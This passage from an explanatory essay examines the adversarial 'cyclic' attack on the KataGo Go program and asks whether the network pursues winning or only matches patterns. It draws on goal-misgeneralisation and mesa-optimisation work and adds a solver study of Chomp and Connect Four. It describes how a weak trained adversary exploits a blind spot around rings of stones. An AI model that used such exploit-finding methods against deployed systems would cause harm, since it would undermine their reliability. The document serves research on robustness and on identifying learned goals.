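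Some critics draw a broader conclusion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on the original attack, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes this remark in *David beats Go-liath* and argues that such systems do not reliably extend what they know to new circumstances. In Marcus's view, "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, not depth of understanding.

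These arguments count against the networks having a general understanding of Go, but they don't all count against their having the aim of the game. Any learner is likely to be weakest where it has practised least, whatever its aim. People also find some positions easier than networks do partly because of how they perceive the board. A person can trace a ring by eye and see that it closes, while a convolutional network has to pass information along it from point to point. The same problem can therefore be easy for a person and hard for a network with the same aim.

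If KataGo plays by learned patterns, they also can't be a stored list of boards. Most positions in a long game are new, and KataGo nearly always plays them well, so its patterns must be broad enough to cover a huge number of positions it never trained on.

### Did the networks miss a natural concept?

In the online discussion of Wu's explanation, several people argued about what the attack implies for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts fit the world so well that very different learners will arrive at them. Liberties and living groups seem like good candidates in Go, because the rules are simple and every human player learns them. One participant therefore counted the attack as strong evidence against the hypothesis. KataGo had apparently learned an approximation of liberties that matched the real concept in almost all normal play, and a weak opponent could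 exploit the difference.

One reply, based on Wu's explanation, is that the data fits two simple concepts. One defines a group's liberties as the set of empty points next to it. The other counts liberties from stone to stone, and it goes wrong on a ring because it doesn't record which stones it has already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a graph and forget to record where it has been. The set definition is mathematically more elegant, but the faulty procedure is easier to carry out because it needs less memory.

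This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. If a slightly wrong concept is easier to learn than the right one, the right one is not natural for that kind of learner. The correct count is trivial for a conventional program, and KataGo's own engine uses one to decide when to remove a group. The programmer Bram Cohen makes a related point in *The weakness of AI Go programs and what it means for the future of AI*. Cohen describes Go as a game about connectivity, considers the weakness very difficult to patch, and sees lessons in it about what AI, traditional software and people are each good and bad at.

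Other participants pointed out that the attack makes sense in terms of living groups and capturing races. The adversary found a plan that people could understand and reuse, though it could have won through a series of odd moves that no human could summarise. This suggests that these concepts describe something real about how the programs play.

Another commenter compared human knowledge of Go to theorems. Suppose one group has 23 liberties, its rival has 22, and nothing complicates the race. A human player can find the winner by comparing the two numbers, without reading dozens of moves ahead. The commenter suspected that the programs may not know such theorems and may only give the right answers most of the time. This fits the pattern interpretation well, but a network that counted liberties incorrectly and then compared the counts correctly would also be right most of the time. To decide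 between these possibilities, we would need to know whether the network computes liberty counts and compares them.

In 2023, the author who opened the discussion suggested that if KataGo almost had the right concepts, with one or two bugs, some adversarial training might remove them. If it had a huge number of misjudgements, each repair would leave room for another exploit. The renewed attacks fit the second possibility better, but nearly all of them still used rings, so they could come from one persistent fault.

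### Exact play in games with known solutions

Nobody can compute perfect play for a full game of Go, so researchers have also tested AlphaZero's training method on games that a solver can analyse completely. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) compared trained agents with exact solvers in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

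Each Chomp position has a number $g$ that shows whether the player to move can win. It is 0 if they will lose against best play. Otherwise it is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that is not the $g$ of any position they can move to. When only the poisoned square is left, $g = 0$. A row of two squares has $g = 1$, because the player can take the other square and leave just the poisoned one, and a row of three has $g = 2$. A player in a winning position should always move to a position where $g = 0$.

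The researchers also trained a second agent by the same method but gave its policy head the solver's best moves as an extra target. They checked both agents in 60 complete games per board, and in a few dozen positions that they reached by random moves:

| Game | Training | Games without an error | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
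| Chomp, 9 by 10 | with solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | with solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | with solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard agent opened every game with a mistake. A version that also received recent board positions did no better. But on square boards, the standard agent found the right move on every winning turn of the games that Kong and colleagues examined.

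Square Chomp boards have a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards. The agent may have learned something like the mirroring rule, or just the right moves for the few positions that arise when one player follows that rule.

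The study shows that self-play can produce strong play without learning the exact structure of a game. Husna and Müller had found something similar in solvable Go endgames, where a strong KataGo network missed many winning moves. But a player can want to win at Chomp without knowing how, and human players have no formula for the rectangular boards either. The Connect Four solver also scores slower wins lower, although the agent was trained only to win. This doesn't explain all the errors, because the researchers' example game swings between winning, drawn and losing positions.

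The results for the second agent on the 10-by-11 board are more relevant to Go. It made no errors in its 60 games but missed the best move in six of 35 random positions. An agent can therefore play the usual lines perfectly without having learned a rule that works in every position. The extra training still helped a lot, so the standard agents seem to have lacked the right training signal more than the capacity to play well. KataGo may fail to learn about rings from self-play for the same reason.

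### The case for the objective reading

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes the attack as getting KataGo to build an unsafe group "confidently". This description is natural because a player with a false belief about one group would behave much as KataGo does. One can defend the objective reading by starting from this similarity and trying to show that the rest of the evaluation is sound.

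The value head is trained on the results of finished games, and the victim's forecast shifts sharply to a loss once its search finds the capture. We would not expect so sharp a shift from a program that scored rings highly regardless of their effect on the result.

Wu's ring-breaking edits provide stronger evidence, because they often made the misjudgement disappear. The network's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to infer the likely winner from the condition of a group. The simplest explanation is that one estimate, perhaps of how many eyes the group has, was wrong only while the ring was closed, and that everything the network calculated from it was reasonable.

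Human players often make errors of this kind. Someone who counts an item twice when adding up a restaurant bill will pay the wrong amount, even though they know what a bill is and intend to pay it. A faulty count could also explain why the error occurs with rings in so many different games.

But these observations are only weak evidence for the objective reading. A network that relied on familiar patterns would also judge broken rings more accurately, because they are more like ordinary groups, and the search produced much of the drop in the estimate. The case for the objective reading would be much stronger if someone located and corrected the faulty estimate inside the network, and found that this one change also corrected the predicted owner of each point, the predicted score and the choice of move.

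### People have blind spots too

An occasional blunder does not prove that a player lacks the aim of the game, because everyone who plays to win sometimes overlooks things that seem obvious afterwards. Defenders of the programs can add that any fixed player of a game as complex as Go will make some mistakes, which an opponent with enough computing power could learn to exploit.

Tseng and colleagues use their standard of human-robustness to separate ordinary imperfection from failures that an ordinary player would avoid. They apply it only to a specified set of opponents because the standard would be impossible to meet against some imaginary ones. For example, a far stronger program could beat the machine but resign as soon as it detected a human. The cyclic adversary doesn't give humans special treatment like this, so a human who takes over from the machine wins by playing better moves.

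The same standard applies to image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. It is uncertain how much people differ from classifiers in this respect. Tseng and colleagues cite 2023 work by Veerabadran and colleagues, who found that subtle changes designed to fool machines can also influence human perception.

A second measure of robustness takes account of how much an attack costs. For a player $\pi$, let $C(\sigma)$ be the compute needed to train an opponent $\sigma$ that uses no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. The player's robustness at level $p$ is

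$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\sigma}\{\,C(\sigma): \sigma \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

An attacker can always win half the games by training an identical player, so $R_{0.5}$ is never more than the compute used to train $\pi$. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network after training with about 10% as much compute, by Tseng and colleagues' estimate, so $R_{0.03}$ for that network was at most about a tenth of its training compute. Knowing only that fixed players have weaknesses, we would not have expected such a weak player to beat the network with so little training.

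In the discussion of Wu's explanation, one participant compared the attack to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen by using a computer to look for holes in his openings. A computer might well find some, but the participant doubted that Carlsen has any comprehensible weakness that a generally weak player could use to win consistently. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the attacker was trained on millions of games against a network that did not learn from them, which would be impossible with Carlsen.

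Finding the attack was still difficult. A member of the attacking team recalled that about half the people who gave an opinion beforehand thought such a weakness was extremely unlikely to turn up, while the other half thought it was too obvious to be worth demonstrating. After the patch against early passing, the team considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue, partly because some processors were idle, and the adversary began to win a few days later.

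People also disagreed about whether humans could have found the attack without a computer. One commenter thought that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas would have needed about ten weeks. Another replied that players had been using strong open-source programs for about six years without finding it. The difficulty of finding the attack suggests that KataGo's judgements are reliable over a very wide range of positions. This counts against a crude version of the pattern reading, in which the network misjudges every unfamiliar position, but it does not show how the network reaches its judgements.

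The clearest difference between these failures and human errors is that people can easily correct theirs. A novice can learn to defend against the rings from one sentence of advice. KataGo cannot take advice and learns only from games, so the difference comes partly from how each learns and is weaker evidence about what either is trying to achieve.

### Does only the search pursue winning?

A third position holds that only the search has the aim of winning, and so rejects the other two positions' assumption that the network is the place to look for it. On this view, the policy head only imitates moves and the value head only predicts results.

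The training loss supports this view because it rewards neither head for winning. It rewards the value head as much for correctly predicting a defeat as for correctly predicting a victory, and it rewards the policy head for matching the search even when the search was wrong.

A programmer could even connect the same network to a search that looks for the lowest chance of winning. The program would then try to lose, although no weight in the network had changed, since the same estimates can serve either aim. The estimates would not suit the new program perfectly, because the value head learned from games in which both sides were trying to win, but they would usually point the search towards bad positions.

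The main objection is that the 2022 KataGo network is a very strong player even without search. The program then follows the policy head, so if anything is directing the play towards a win, it must be in the network. This behaviour is enough for a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the network to have learned to search for good moves internally. A network without internal search could still play well by copying an expert's moves, without representing what they are for.

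The disagreement is partly about what to call an aim, but it also involves a factual question about how the heads produce their outputs. Someone who holds the objective reading could give up the claim that the network wants to win and still maintain that its forecasts depend on the facts that decide the game. If the third position is right, the heads never had an aim, so the losing positions cannot show that they have lost one. Those positions can only show how the heads make their forecasts and where the forecasts go wrong.

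### Can behaviour decide between them?

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of two goals that produce identical behaviour. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. One agent wants to press the button, and the other wants the lamp to be on. Both press the button as often as they can, so an observer cannot tell them apart until someone disconnects the lamp.

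Players can also overvalue ignoring a ring for different reasons. Suppose that ignoring a ring will certainly lead to its capture and a loss. One player wants to win but gives the capture only a 1% chance. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, this player values ignoring the ring at $0.99-0.01=0.98$. A second player expects the capture but wrongly counts the lost stones as points, and also arrives at 0.98. A third has no opinion about the capture and gives the position 0.98 because similar boards usually led to wins.

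All three players would ignore the ring. After the capture, the second would still be satisfied, while the others would expect to lose. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances drops sharply at that point, so the second player is a poor model of it. The first player corresponds to the objective reading and the third to the pattern reading. These two players would respond the same way before and after the capture, so collecting more games of the same kind would not show which reading is right.

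New situations can provide more evidence, as the rule-change test did, but defenders of either reading can fit it to many results. A defender of the objective reading can attribute a failure to another false belief, and a defender of the pattern reading can explain a success by saying that the network's patterns were broader than expected. The agent-and-device measure does not remove this freedom, because someone has to choose in advance which goals and rules are plausible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

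Researchers could also teach the network a new aim and check whether it applies that aim in rare positions. Reversing the labels in some ordinary positions, so that the player with less area wins, would be a weak test, because training could reverse the network's evaluations by flipping the sign of the final output, which would work equally well on either reading. Changing what counts as area, for instance by making every corner point worth ten, would be more demanding, because the network would have to combine the new count with what it knew about the status of groups. If it learned the new aim from a few openings and applied it correctly to unfamiliar fights, the pattern reading would be hard to maintain. A failure would be less informative, because the network might represent the usual aim in a form that a small amount of training cannot adjust.
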